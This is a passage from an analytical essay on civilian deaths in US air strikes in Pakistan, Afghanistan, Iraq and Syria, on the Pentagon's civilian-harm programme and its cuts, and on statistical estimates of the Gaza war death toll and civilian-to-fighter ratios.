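| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 | 0.37 |
| July 2011 to May 2013 | 106 | 83 | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| After May 2013 | 61 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

This pattern fits both a rule that officials phased in over two years and a campaign that was gradually improving for other reasons. The CIA had years of practice by then, missiles with smaller warheads were available, and according to the researchers, the most threatening leaders in Pakistan were already dead. The break also came within weeks or months of the US raid that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, which badly hurt relations with Pakistan and made every strike there more politically damaging.

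Raman and colleagues reply that better technology matters only as far as the rules make officials use it to protect civilians. They are partly right, since a camera that can spot a child doesn't protect that child if the rules allow the strike anyway. The number of combatants killed per strike stayed nearly constant, which suggests that smaller warheads alone don't explain the fall, because a smaller blast would probably have killed fewer fighters too. But better intelligence could still be part of the explanation, since it would also have let crews kill the same number of fighters while killing fewer bystanders.

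The researchers wanted to use Afghanistan, where the rule did not apply, as a comparison group, but lacked the data. To estimate that the rule saved 320 civilians, they gave each later strike a death toll drawn at random from Obama's earlier strikes, which killed an average of 2.8 civilians each, and subtracted the actual toll. This assumes that nothing would have improved after 2011 without the rule, so the estimate is not independent evidence that the rule reduced civilian deaths.

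In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the same three researchers go further and conclude that such strikes involve no trade-off between protecting civilians and military necessity. They point out that no attack on the US homeland came from Pakistan after the change. But the number of combatants killed per month fell from about 32 to 17, and it is hard to know whether this was because the rule spared some dangerous people or because the CIA had run out of targets. The conclusion is also harder to apply to a declared war, where troops under fire may need a strike immediately.

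Civilian deaths in Pakistan did fall substantially, and the rule probably caused some of the decline. But the evidence that it caused a sudden drop in July 2011 is weak.

### The 2009 directive in Afghanistan

The rules changed in Afghanistan on 2 July 2009, when General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the NATO-led force there, issued a tactical directive, which the ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force* reprints. He allowed air strikes and artillery fire on residential compounds only under limited conditions, which remain secret, and told leaders to weigh the gain from each strike against the long-term cost of civilian deaths. Troops could still call for a strike in self-defence if they had no other option. McChrystal's reasoning was mainly strategic. He wrote that the Taliban could not defeat the coalition militarily, "but we can defeat ourselves" by turning Afghans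 against it.

The United Nations Assistance Mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) counted civilian deaths from air attacks before and after the directive. It recorded 359 in 2009, according to a statement reproduced by Casualty Monitor (2010), and 171 in 2010, according to the *Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict 2010* (2011), which it wrote with Afghanistan's human rights commission (AIHRC). The Afghanistan Analysts Network (2010), a research group in Kabul, gives UNAMA's figures for the first half of each year, and subtracting these from the annual totals gives the second halves. *Combined Forces Air Component Commander 2008-2013 Airpower Statistics*, from AFCENT, the US Air Force command for the region, gives the number of weapons that aircraft released each month. Dividing deaths by weapons released shows how much of the change came from fewer strikes.

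| Period | Weapons released | Civilian deaths from air attack | Deaths per 1,000 weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–June 2009 | 2,081 | 191 | 92 |
| July–December 2009 | 2,066 | 168 | 81 |
| January–June 2010 | 1,439 | 69 | 48 |
| July–December 2010 | 3,661 | 102 | 28 |

In the first six months under the directive, aircraft released almost as many weapons as before, and civilian deaths fell by only 12%. A September 2009 strike on two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz killed dozens of civilians and accounts for much of the deaths in that period. In the first half of 2010, aircraft released 31% fewer weapons than a year earlier and civilian deaths per weapon were 48% lower, which together reduced civilian deaths by 64%.

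After General David Petraeus took over, he issued a revised directive in August 2010 that kept the emphasis on protecting civilians but stopped lower commanders from adding restrictions of their own. Aircraft released two and a half times as many weapons in the second half of the year as in the first, partly because more troops were fighting. Civilian deaths rose by only 48%, so deaths per weapon fell again. The rate was still low in 2012, when aircraft released 4,084 weapons and killed 126 civilians by the UN's count, or 31 per 1,000 weapons.

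These rates are approximate because the UN counted attacks by any aircraft, while the Air Force figures may leave out army helicopters. But the UN used much the same methods in both years, so comparing the two years should be more reliable than either rate alone. The military's tally also fell, although the Los Angeles Times' *Afghan civilian deaths caused by allied forces rise* (2010) notes that it was lower than the UN's count of 69 for the first half of 2010.

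UNAMA attributed the fall to the directive. That seems broadly right, because the directive restricted strikes on homes, where civilians are most likely to be, and the rate fell even as the fighting grew. But some of the fall may be regression to the mean, because the first half of 2009 included an air strike in Farah province in May that killed dozens of civilians and helped prompt the directive. Intelligence and surveillance flights recorded by AFCENT also rose 52%, from 18,898 in 2009 to 28,747 in 2010, so crews were probably better informed about who was on the ground.

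Nobody has a matching count of the Taliban killed, so the ratio for these years is unknown. If crews killed fewer fighters per weapon because they no longer bombed the compounds where fighters sheltered, the ratio fell less than civilian deaths did.

Restraint may also have led to more deaths among soldiers. Raman and colleagues, citing research by Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro, write that McChrystal's proposed medal for "courageous restraint" failed because it saved civilians but led to more American casualties. Petraeus and Christopher Kolenda, a former adviser to the NATO command, report that between 2010 and 2012 civilian casualties caused by the NATO-led force fell by 41% while US losses in ground fighting fell by 22%. These figures don't settle whether restraint endangered soldiers, because they start in the year Petraeus relaxed the limits and cover a period in which the coalition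 gained ground.

### The looser rules of 2017

Under President Trump, the US loosened its rules for air strikes in Afghanistan. In October 2017 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis told Congress that he had dropped a requirement that the enemy be close to Afghan or American forces before US aircraft could attack. Crews could now strike Taliban fighters wherever they found them.

In *Afghanistan’s Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes, 2017-2020* (2020), Neta Crawford, a political scientist who co-directed the Costs of War project at Brown University, blamed the looser rules for a "massive increase" in civilian casualties. She calculated that the number of civilians killed by US-led air strikes rose by 330% between 2016 and 2019. The UN mission's total for all air forces, including Afghanistan's own, rose from 250 to 700.

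The US military rejected Crawford's study as one-sided, complaining that it relied on disputed data and ignored the civilians killed by the Taliban and Islamic State (Gul 2020, *US Slams New Study on Afghan Civilian Casualties*). Harm done by the Taliban has no bearing on whether American strikes killed more people than before. The complaint about the data deserves more weight, but counting errors would have to be extreme, and to have changed a lot in three years, to produce a fourfold rise on their own.

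Most of the increase came from more strikes. By the Air Force's count, aircraft under US command released 1,337 weapons in Afghanistan in 2016 and 7,423 in 2019, 5.6 times as many. Civilian deaths from US-led strikes were 4.3 times as high, so deaths per weapon fell by almost a quarter. One possible reason is that crews have more time to plan strikes on fighters far from any battle than strikes to help troops under fire.

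So the share claim may have held up while the number claim failed badly, as in the hypothetical campaign where an air force tripled its strikes after getting guided bombs. It is hard to say how many of the extra deaths the rule change caused, because the United States also sent more troops and adopted a more aggressive strategy in 2017. After the US agreement with the Taliban in February 2020, American strikes fell sharply, and so did civilian deaths from them.

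The two Afghan rule changes therefore worked differently. The 2009 directive limited the kinds of places aircraft could hit, and deaths per weapon fell. The 2017 change let aircraft hit fighters who had been off limits, and the number of weapons used rose.

### Building and cutting the civilian-harm programme

In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State operative. Five months later, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm in all US operations. The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, published in August 2022, had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. To reduce misidentification, "red teams" would challenge planners' beliefs about a target, staff would train to resist bias, and commands would share standards for identifying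 targets. The plan also set up a single database of civilian harm and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress then wrote into law.

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reviewed the plan in May 2026. By February 2025, the military had mostly completed seven of the eleven objectives and partly completed four, though an appendix to the review gives the split as six and five. It had fully met none by the deadline. Some of the problems began before the Trump administration. Fourteen Pentagon organisations had trouble hiring qualified staff, and the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan came out.

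That December meeting was the committee's last. In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army each proposed closing the centre or shrinking it drastically, and in May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it. By April 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still had not announced a decision, but much of the programme had stopped. The Army ended funding for red-team instructors and for the database, which was due to start operating in October 2025. The centre lost many of its staff and leaders. An official at one combatant command, a headquarters that runs US operations in a region or field, said the command had shed most of its civilian-harm staff by March 2025.

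The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon may not be complying with a civilian casualty policy that federal law requires. Joint Staff and command officials warned that the cuts raise the risk of civilian deaths and failed strikes, and that misidentified targets waste munitions. The under secretary for policy replied that the centre still had full-time staff and that the department was complying with the law, and refused to draw up a plan to ensure compliance. The inspector general left both of its recommendations open.

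Critics thought the review too mild. A former chief of harm assessments at the centre called it a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026). An analysis in Just Security says the Pentagon is violating federal law and notes concerns about the new inspector general's political independence. It also finds that much of the review matches earlier research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict. In July 2026 The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had scrapped the harm database and was developing an AI assistant to speed up casualty assessments. That month Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers accused Hegseth of "gutting" the programme, and The Intercept linked the cuts to his firing of the military's top lawyers, who advise commanders on the laws of war.

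Trump relaxed the near-certainty standard in 2017, including for parts of Somalia, and Biden restored a version of it in 2022. CBS News reported in February 2025 that Hegseth had eased the limits on strikes outside war zones and given commanders more freedom to choose targets.

In 2025 the US loosened its rules while its weapons stayed the same, but the casualty figures can't yet show the effect. The deadly US campaign in Yemen came that spring, and the strike on the school in Minab followed in February 2026. Emily Tripp, who runs Airwars, took the Pentagon's own casualty report for 2025 as a sign that the US military is "increasingly ill-prepared" to protect civilians while fighting. But these campaigns had new enemies, new targets and far more strikes than the ones before them, so there is no matching "before" period. The action plan was also never fully in force, so it is impossible to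 say how many lives it would have saved. The cuts probably did harm, because they removed people whose job was to catch the kinds of mistakes that had killed civilians before.

The loss of the database makes that harder to find out. On the day the inspector general's review came out, the top US commander overseeing the war in Iran dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools.

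## Why precise strikes kill civilians, from strike records and site visits

Reporters can sometimes check such reports by visiting the places that bombs hit. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal did so in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017, in areas that Iraqi and Kurdish forces had just retaken from Islamic State. They tried to find every strike in an area, including those that killed only fighters or nobody at all, to work out how often a strike killed civilians.

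### One strike in five, or one in 157

Airwars' interview *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) describes how the investigators surveyed the centre of Qayyarah, a town south of Mosul where about one house in four lay in ruins. They went street by street from a chosen starting point and compared satellite images from before and after the fighting to avoid missing any destroyed buildings. They excluded damage with other causes, such as houses that residents had demolished in revenge against Islamic State members. They interviewed hundreds of witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and checked each reported death with health officials, security forces or local administrators.

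An investigation of 103 air strikes in three areas found that about one in five had killed civilians, 75 people in all. The US-led coalition had acknowledged none of these deaths. According to Democracy Now! (2017), the coalition's own data listed 89 strikes that killed civilians out of more than 14,000 in Iraq, or one in 157. Strikes in the sample therefore killed civilians about 31 times as often.

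Some of that gap comes from location. The sample covers built-up places, while the 14,000 strikes include attacks on fighters and vehicles in open country, where there are fewer civilians. But the coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in only two of the about 450 strikes it had logged in Qayyarah district, or one in 225, and it later changed one of those two to an injury.

Chance could also have affected the rate in a sample of 103. If the sample were random, the true rate would probably lie between 14% and 29%, and even 14% is more than 20 times the coalition's rate. A bigger worry is that Iraq's air force may have carried out some of the strikes, because it bombed the same areas. Only 21 of the 75 deaths came from strikes within 50 m of a location in the coalition's log. Khan says the rate was also one in five among the strikes that she and Gopal could attribute to the coalition alone.

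Several other biases probably made the rate too low. Relatives of Islamic State members had fled or were in camps, so the sample misses any of their children who were killed. The sample also leaves out West Mosul and ends before December 2016, when a rule change let commanders closer to the front call in strikes. The coalition had better informants in this region than in western Iraq because a large tribe here had long worked with US forces. The study has no count of dead fighters, so it gives a rate per strike but no civilian-to-combatant ratio.

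### The Pentagon's own files

Khan then sued the Pentagon for its internal assessments of reported civilian harm. She obtained more than 1,300 of them, covering air strikes in Iraq and Syria from September 2014 to January 2018, and published most of them in the *New York Times* in December 2021. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, went through them again to see why civilians had died. (Oona Hathaway is a professor of international law at Yale.)

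An assessment usually began with an allegation, most often from Airwars. Military reviewers compared it with strike logs, chat records and video, and deemed it "credible" if they thought the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. They found just over 200 allegations credible and rejected about 1,100. Khan visited the sites of 60 incidents they had deemed credible and about three dozen others. At 35 sites she could find the exact point of impact and interview survivors.

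| Cause | Share of accepted cases in the files | Share of casualties in the files | Share of incidents at visited sites | Share of casualties at visited sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone entered the target area after the weapon's release | over half | 10% | — | — |
| Planners failed to detect civilians | a fifth | slightly under a fifth | 37% | nearly three quarters |
| Explosives or fuel at the target blew up (a secondary explosion) | — | nearly a third | — | half |
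| Misidentification | 4% | — | 17% | nearly a third |

The rows overlap because one strike can go wrong in several ways. The most common problem in the files is a person walking into view in the seconds before impact, which video captures well. Video is much worse at showing a family indoors. The reviewers relied on it almost entirely, although the footage often lasted only seconds or minutes and smoke frequently obscured it. Across all the files, military officials visited one site and interviewed survivors or eyewitnesses in one other case. At the sites she visited, Khan counted nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the coalition had acknowledged.

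### Misses and oversized blasts

In *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis paper for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, Larry Lewis found two main causes of civilian harm, collateral damage around a real enemy and misidentification. Other causes, such as weapon malfunctions, were much less frequent. Lewis credits guided weapons and better planning tools with lowering the relative number of civilian casualties in US operations. Nearly every bomb in the war against Islamic State was guided, so the strike records show the mistakes that remained but not how many deaths guidance prevented.

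Guidance makes smaller weapons practical, which can also reduce deaths from oversized blasts if crews use them. In November 2016, as two civilian cars were passing, an aircrew attacked an Islamic State vehicle in Mosul with larger munitions than necessary because it wanted to save the smaller ones for later. Military reviewers wrote that no rule forbade the choice, but that saving munitions should not have been the main consideration.

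When a person walks into the target area, a crew can sometimes steer a laser-guided missile away in flight, but the crew has to see the person first. In one strike on a senior figure at a funeral in Mosul, which killed two civilians, both aircraft overhead had zoomed in on him. The reviewers recommended using another aircraft with a wider view.

### People and explosives that planners did not know about

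In March 2016, video of a suspected chemical weapons site in West Mosul showed ten children playing nearby. Planners classed them as "transient", meaning only passing through, and chose to bomb at night. One participant in the target meeting objected that the children probably lived there, given local customs about where children may play. The reviewers later accepted that ten children had died. Khan found that 21 members of one family had died.

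Another strike, in November 2016, levelled a house to kill two fighters who had tried to get into it, and killed eight members of a family sheltering inside, including a week-old baby. Crews usually scanned briefly for people outdoors before they fired, but Iraqi authorities and the coalition were telling residents to stay at home, so seeing no one outside was poor evidence that a house was empty.

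Better guidance can spare people next door to a correctly chosen target, but a bomb that brings down the right building can still kill civilians inside it.

Precise strikes also kill civilians when the intelligence behind them is old. In March 2017, aircraft hit four targets in Tabqa, in Syria, as US-backed forces prepared to enter the town. Planners had chosen the sites long before. They had identified one as an Islamic State headquarters from a single report from October 2016, and they had about a minute of video of the site. The reviewers concluded that the strikes on two supposed headquarters had killed ten civilians. The intelligence on a third target, a supposed weapons factory, was between ten and 28 months old and described the building as a former bakery.

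Planners can also misjudge what is stored at the target. In June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed a car bomb factory in Hawija, northern Iraq. The US planners who prepared the strike expected no civilian deaths and thought the nearest thing at risk was a shed. The explosives in the factory destroyed 111 buildings and killed as many as 70 civilians, many of whom had probably fled there from fighting elsewhere. The Air Force's chief of targets told investigators that staff had spent hours reworking the plan to make its collateral damage estimate "executable". They did this partly by choosing smaller weapons, which reduce the calculated blast but not the blast from explosives stored in the building.

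At the Pentagon's request, the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, studied the causes of civilian harm across the whole 2017 siege of Raqqa. Its researchers interviewed over 80 people and read thousands of pages of strike logs, casualty assessments and after-action reports, according to *Civilian Casualties*, an article about the study. They mainly blamed conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022).

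RAND also criticised decisions made before the strikes. Encircling the city probably increased civilian harm. Relying on air power with few US troops lowered the danger to those troops but raised it for civilians, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and allies didn't do enough to lessen civilian casualties*. Critics of remote weapons warn about this trade-off. It may also worsen intelligence, since fewer soldiers are on the ground to look inside buildings.

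### Seeing what they expected to see

Khan and Gopal chose the September 2015 bombing of Basim Razzo's home in Mosul as a best case for the coalition, which had time to watch the site and plan the attack. Drones filmed two neighbouring houses that analysts took for an Islamic State headquarters. The analysts saw up to seven men outside and someone opening and closing a gate for vehicles, which they interpreted as access control. They saw no weapons, but reasoned that Islamic State fighters usually hid them. The strike killed Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew.

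In this case the analysts thought the absence of weapons was consistent with a headquarters, so seeing no weapons could not change their minds. They also saw no women, but Khan points out that many women rarely left home under Islamic State, so a family house would often have looked the same from above.

Near Raqqa in November 2016, a task force looking for an explosives factory saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate, a bomb ingredient. It struck a truck leaving the compound and saw what looked like a secondary explosion, which helped justify strikes on three buildings. Reviewers later found neither ammonium nitrate nor secondary explosions. What the task force saw was the blast reflecting off a nearby building, and the compound was more likely a cotton gin. The military accepted that two civilians had died.

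Better images would have prevented some of these errors. In a 2015 strike in Ramadi, a crew saw a fighter dragging an "unknown heavy object". Airwars notes that reviewers replayed the video on a 62-inch high-definition television and saw that the object was a small person. The military accepted that the strike had killed a child.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

In the Kabul drone strike, US forces misidentified the target and failed to see who was nearby. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US troops and many more Afghans at the city's airport. US forces expected another attack and were looking for an Islamic State member driving a car carrying explosives.

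The watchers spent hours following a car driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid charity. They saw him load a package "gingerly" and stop at a Taliban checkpoint, and they saw someone open and shut a gate behind the car. They took each of these as a sign of an attack. Ahmadi was running errands, and his usual work included collecting water for aid deliveries.

None of those acts distinguishes a bomber from an aid worker, but analysts who treat them as suspicious can grow more confident over hours of video. If a bomber and an aid worker are equally likely to do something, seeing it should not change the odds. Analysts who start with a one-in-ten suspicion and see five such acts should still be at one in ten. But if they wrongly treat each act as twice as likely from a bomber, the odds double five times, from 1 to 9 up to 32 to 9, and they become 78% sure.

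The missile struck the car as Ahmadi pulled into his family's home. Trees and a courtyard overhang limited the drone camera's view, and RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) notes that children were outside the video frame. The strike killed seven of them. A service member described the explosions that followed as "massive", and the military first took them as evidence of explosives in the car. Officials later thought that a propane or gas tank had probably exploded. Marguiles's *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (2025) records that the US Air Force's inspector general concluded that a lack of high-resolution video had contributed.

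The missile hit the car the crew had aimed at. It killed ten civilians and no combatants, and a more accurate missile would have done the same. A smaller warhead might have spared some of the children, but not Ahmadi.

### How often the target is wrong

Estimates of how much civilian harm comes from misidentification run from 4% to about half. The 4% comes from the Pentagon files, while Khan found 17% in her site visits. If her percentage refers to the 35 sites where she found survivors, it represents six strikes, and the true figure could plausibly be from 8% to 33%, which is at least twice the Pentagon's rate.

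The highest estimate is for Afghanistan, where misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces, according to a 2018 report by CNA, a US defence research centre where Lewis worked. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a helicopter crew, expecting an attack, fired on a convoy carrying women and children.

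The Afghan figure counts casualties, so the fairest comparison is with the "nearly a third" of casualties at Khan's sites. The Afghan figure also includes shootings by ground troops, who often had only seconds to judge whether a driver approaching a checkpoint was dangerous. Troops in Afghanistan could sometimes examine the dead, which almost nobody did after air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

Lewis's main complaint was that the US had worked hard to reduce collateral damage but had paid less attention to misidentification, the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. He recommends waiting longer before firing when possible, and using better optics and longer surveillance. He also notes that operations with Afghan partners tended to harm fewer civilians than those international forces conducted alone, and suggests that local forces can more easily tell a threat from normal behaviour.

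All these percentages are shares of the harm, but the earlier model needs the fraction of all strikes that hit a wrong target. Multiplying Khan and Gopal's one in five by Khan's 17% suggests that about 3% of strikes, or one in 30, killed civilians after a misidentification. The military's figures give 4% of one in 157, or about one strike in 3,900. The first estimate is rough because it combines two samples, and both omit strikes on wrong targets that were empty. Still, one in 30 seems much closer to the truth, because the military rarely checked on the ground.

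### The military's reply

After RAND's Raqqa study, the Pentagon's press secretary defended its record partly by saying that no other military works as hard to limit civilian harm, "and yet we still cause it", Lolita Baldor reported for the Associated Press. RAND agreed that the coalition had followed procedures that go beyond the law of war, and did not accuse it of breaking that law.

A stronger objection is that assessments follow allegations, so a strike that harmed nobody rarely produces a file, and a large disaster is more likely to attract attention than a small one. Percentages from the files, or from Khan's visits to the same incidents, may therefore not be typical of all strikes. The gap between 4% and 17% could also partly reflect which sites she was able to visit. Comparing the military's explanation of each strike with hers would be a fairer test.

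The objection applies much less to the 2017 study, because Khan and Gopal chose streets and then recorded every strike they found there, whether or not anyone had complained. It is still unclear how well the three areas they studied represent the rest of the war. Those areas had better informants than western Iraq and less street fighting than West Mosul.

Officials also say they have intelligence that outsiders lack, so a man whose neighbours call him a shopkeeper may have been a fighter. Site visits can't rule this out. Khan and Gopal partly addressed this problem by obtaining more than 100 sets of coordinates for suspected Islamic State sites from local informants, and by interviewing people who were, if anything, pro-government. The officials' argument doesn't apply to small children, whom Khan found among the casualties in 62% of incidents, compared with 27% in the military's files.

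The military also lacked information that outsiders had. A former senior US military official told Khan that units would almost never learn they had misidentified a target, because nobody followed behind to ask. More than a month before publishing, Khan and Gopal sent the coalition names, photographs and witnesses' contact details for every reported death within 360 m of one of its logged strikes. The coalition answered other questions but did not comment on those deaths. In April 2018 it accepted as credible an allegation it had previously rejected, about a strike Khan had reported at an electricity substation in East Mosul. According to Hathaway and Khan, that strike killed 18 civilians.

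## Mortality studies of the Gaza war

Israel has kept foreign reporters out of Gaza since October 2023, except on escorted visits, so reporters could not repeat the street-by-street survey of Qayyarah there. Researchers have instead estimated how many people died and how many of them were fighters, and counted the rest as civilians. If T is all deaths and K is the fighters among them, the ratio of civilians to fighters killed is (T − K) / K. People dispute both numbers, and an error in K affects both parts of the ratio, because each fighter missing from K is counted as a civilian.

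### How many people died

The health ministry in Gaza, part of the territory's Hamas-run government, publishes a list of the dead by name and age but doesn't separate civilians from fighters. Its toll had reached 74,618 by 5 November 2026, according to *Gaza death toll rises to 74,618 since October 2023, with 175,925 injured* (2026), from the Palestinian news agency WAFA.

Israeli officials spent most of the war rejecting these figures. In January 2026 a senior Israeli officer told reporters that the army also put the toll at around 70,000 (Fabian, *IDF believes 70,000 Gazans killed in war, as claimed by Hamas*). The army then said that the published details did not reflect its official data (Ayyub, 2026, *Israel military reported to accept death toll of around 70,000 in Gaza*). Airwars had already checked the lists independently. It collected nearly 3,000 names of civilians killed in the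 first 17 days, mostly from relatives' posts, and found 75% of them on the ministry's first list (*Patterns of harm analysis*).

The ministry's toll excludes unrecovered bodies, which officials in Gaza put at about 10,000. Researchers have estimated how many deaths it misses using two methods that don't depend on the ministry's total.

One is capture–recapture, which ecologists developed to count animals. Suppose a town has two lists of its war dead. The hospital's list has 100 names, a list built from online obituaries has 80, and 40 names are on both. The hospital therefore caught half of the people in the obituaries. If it also caught half of everyone who died, the total is 200. The general formula is

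N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of names on both. Together the lists name 140 different people, so 60 deaths are on neither.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. If families who reached a hospital were also more likely to post an obituary, the overlap is too big and the estimate too low. Missed matches make the estimate too high. If different spellings hide ten of the 40 matches, the estimate rises from 200 to 267. A third list lets researchers estimate how strongly each pair of lists is linked, but not a link common to all three.

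*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 64,260 people died from injuries between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The study used three lists: the ministry's hospital records, the ministry's online survey of bereaved families, and obituaries on social media. The estimate is an average of several statistical models, each of which allowed for different links between the lists. The ministry had reported 37,877 deaths, according to *Gaza*, an account of the study by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), so by this estimate it had missed about 41%.

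Two of the three lists came from the ministry. A family that died together with nobody left to report them could be missing from all three. Jamaluddine and colleagues knew the age and sex of only 28,257 of the dead, of whom 59% were women, children or people aged 65 and over. Those 28,257 are less than half of the estimated total, so the percentage holds for the whole toll only if the rest of the dead had a similar mix of ages and sexes.

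The other method is a household survey. Michael Spagat of Royal Holloway, University of London, led the Gaza Mortality Survey, in which Palestinian interviewers visited 2,000 households over seven days from 30 December 2024. The results appeared in The Lancet Global Health in February 2026. According to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2026), the team estimated 75,200 violent deaths up to 5 January 2025, and another 16,300 from disease and other non-violent causes. According to The New Arab's *Lancet study estimates Gaza death toll above 75,000 in first 16 months*, the ministry's count for the same date was 49,090, about 35% below the survey's estimate of violent deaths.

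The 2,000 households had 9,729 members, each representing about 229 of Gaza's 2.2 million people. An estimate of 75,200 deaths is therefore based on about 330 reported deaths. With that many deaths, chance alone would produce an error of about 11% either way, and the error is larger in practice because families often died together.

*Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* (Eyal, 2026) reports that two Israeli critics, the demographer Sergio DellaPergola and Mark Zlochin, wrote to the journal that the survey may have counted some deaths twice. Eyal's Hebrew version adds that GPS data indicate that interviewers covered some areas twice. Interviewing a household twice duplicates its living members as well as its dead, so it mainly makes the sample smaller than it looks. Two households listing the same dead brother would be a worse error, because it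 would inflate only the deaths. But about a third of the reported deaths would have to be duplicates for the survey's estimate to fall to the ministry's count. The capture–recapture study, which used quite different data, also found a large undercount.

Nobody has published a survey of the whole war. The ministry's lists were missing roughly 26,000 deaths in January 2025. If none of these had been added since, the toll would now be about 100,000. The ministry has been adding earlier deaths, so the real toll is probably between its count of 74,618 and 100,000.

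### How many of them were fighters

Hamas has confirmed the deaths of some leaders but rarely those of ordinary fighters. Israel's figures for fighters killed have risen and fallen. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, a security official implied in November 2023 that Israel had killed more than 10,000 fighters, and a military assessment the next month put the number at 7,860. The army gave a figure of 13,000 in February 2024, 12,000 a week later, 17,000 in August and 14,000 in October. Before the ceasefire of October 2025 it claimed at least 22,000, and The Jerusalem Post later reported the army's figure as around 25,000.

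If 22,000 of the 70,000 deaths that the Israeli officer accepted were fighters, 2.2 civilians died for each fighter, which is within the army's usual claim of two to three. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has said the ratio was closer to 1.

In August 2025, +972 Magazine and its partners reported on a classified Israeli military intelligence database of 47,653 people whom the army considers active members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In May 2025 the army listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. Counting the other 44,100 dead as civilians gives 5.0 civilians per fighter and a civilian share of 83%. If only the certain deaths are counted as fighters, the figures are 6.2 and 86%. The army did not dispute the database figures at first, but three weeks later it called them incorrect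 without giving others.

The main Israeli objection to this calculation is a good one. Each entry requires a name and a piece of intelligence, so the database misses fighters whose bodies nobody could identify and gunmen who belonged to neither group. Intelligence officers who knew the database told +972 Magazine that the true number was probably higher. But it would have to be much higher to support the official claim. With 53,000 dead, a ratio of three civilians per fighter would require 13,250 dead fighters, and a ratio of two would require about 17,700, so the database would have to be missing between a third and a half of the dead fighters.

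Israel's own figures also conflict. Israel Hayom (2024) reported from a classified army briefing that by September 2024 the army had confirmed the identities of 10,000 of an estimated 17,000 dead fighters. That is more than the intelligence database listed as certain eight months later. The briefing was at Southern Command, the headquarters in charge of Gaza. One intelligence source dismissed the command's totals to +972 Magazine as "tall tales".

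Critics question the army's totals because early in the war it relied on commanders' reports of how many "terrorists" their men had killed. +972 Magazine describes a battalion in Rafah that reported killing about 100 "terrorists", although one of its officers said that all but two had been unarmed. An investigation by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz found that of 200 "terrorists" whom the army said one division had killed, only ten could be verified as Hamas operatives. These two cases may be among the worst, but commanders had a reason to overcount because the army measured success partly by the number of fighters killed.

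### Working it out from age and sex

When it isn't known which of the dead were fighters, researchers can look at deaths among people unlikely to have been fighters. Very few women, small children or old people fight for Hamas. If bombs and shells killed civilian men at about the same rate as women, any extra deaths among men should be those of fighters.

*Mortality risk for healthcare workers and journalists in the Gaza Strip* has figures that allow a rough version. By 30 April 2024 the ministry had reported 34,535 deaths, of whom an estimated 14,675 were men and 8,920 were women. Before the war Gaza had about 672,000 men and 655,000 women, so 1.36% of the women had died. At the same rate, about 9,200 men would have died as civilians. The other 5,500 would be fighters, which gives a ratio of 5.3 and a civilian share of 84%, close to the database's figure. (Removing the 47,653 listed fighters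 from the male population first raises the number to about 6,200 and lowers the ratio to 4.6.)

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal risk. Men probably went out more, to find food or dig for survivors, and if so, fewer of the dead were fighters. Conetta's estimate for Baghdad assumed that civilian men faced double the risk, but in Gaza any factor above 1.6 would mean that no fighters died, which can't be right. The army's claim in February 2024 of 12,000 dead fighters implies an implausibly low risk for civilian men. If those fighters were all on the ministry's list, civilian men had died at less than a third of the rate of women.

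An Israeli analyst could answer that many dead fighters never reached the list because they died in tunnels or their comrades buried them. If the ministry missed 5,000 fighters' deaths, the ratio in the example would fall from 5.3 to 2.8. The method also counts all boys under 18 as civilians, though some were fighters.

The records of age and sex are another weakness. Figures from Gaza's Government Media Office for the same date give 9,780 men and 9,801 women killed, which would mean that no fighters were among the dead. The Hamas-run office has an interest in that result, and the ministry's estimates look more credible.

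The survey gives a lower limit on the ratio of civilian to fighter deaths with much less guesswork. Women, children and people over 64 accounted for 42,200 of the 75,200 violent deaths it estimated. Even if every man aged 18 to 64 who died was a fighter, that makes 33,000 fighters and a ratio of 1.3. Netanyahu's ratio of 1 was therefore too low for the period the survey covers, unless the survey was badly wrong about the age and sex of the dead or many women and teenagers fought.

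| Period and source of the counts | All deaths | Fighters | Ratio | Civilian share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To April 2024: ministry's toll, equal risk for civilian men and women | 34,535 | about 5,500 | 5.3 | 84% |
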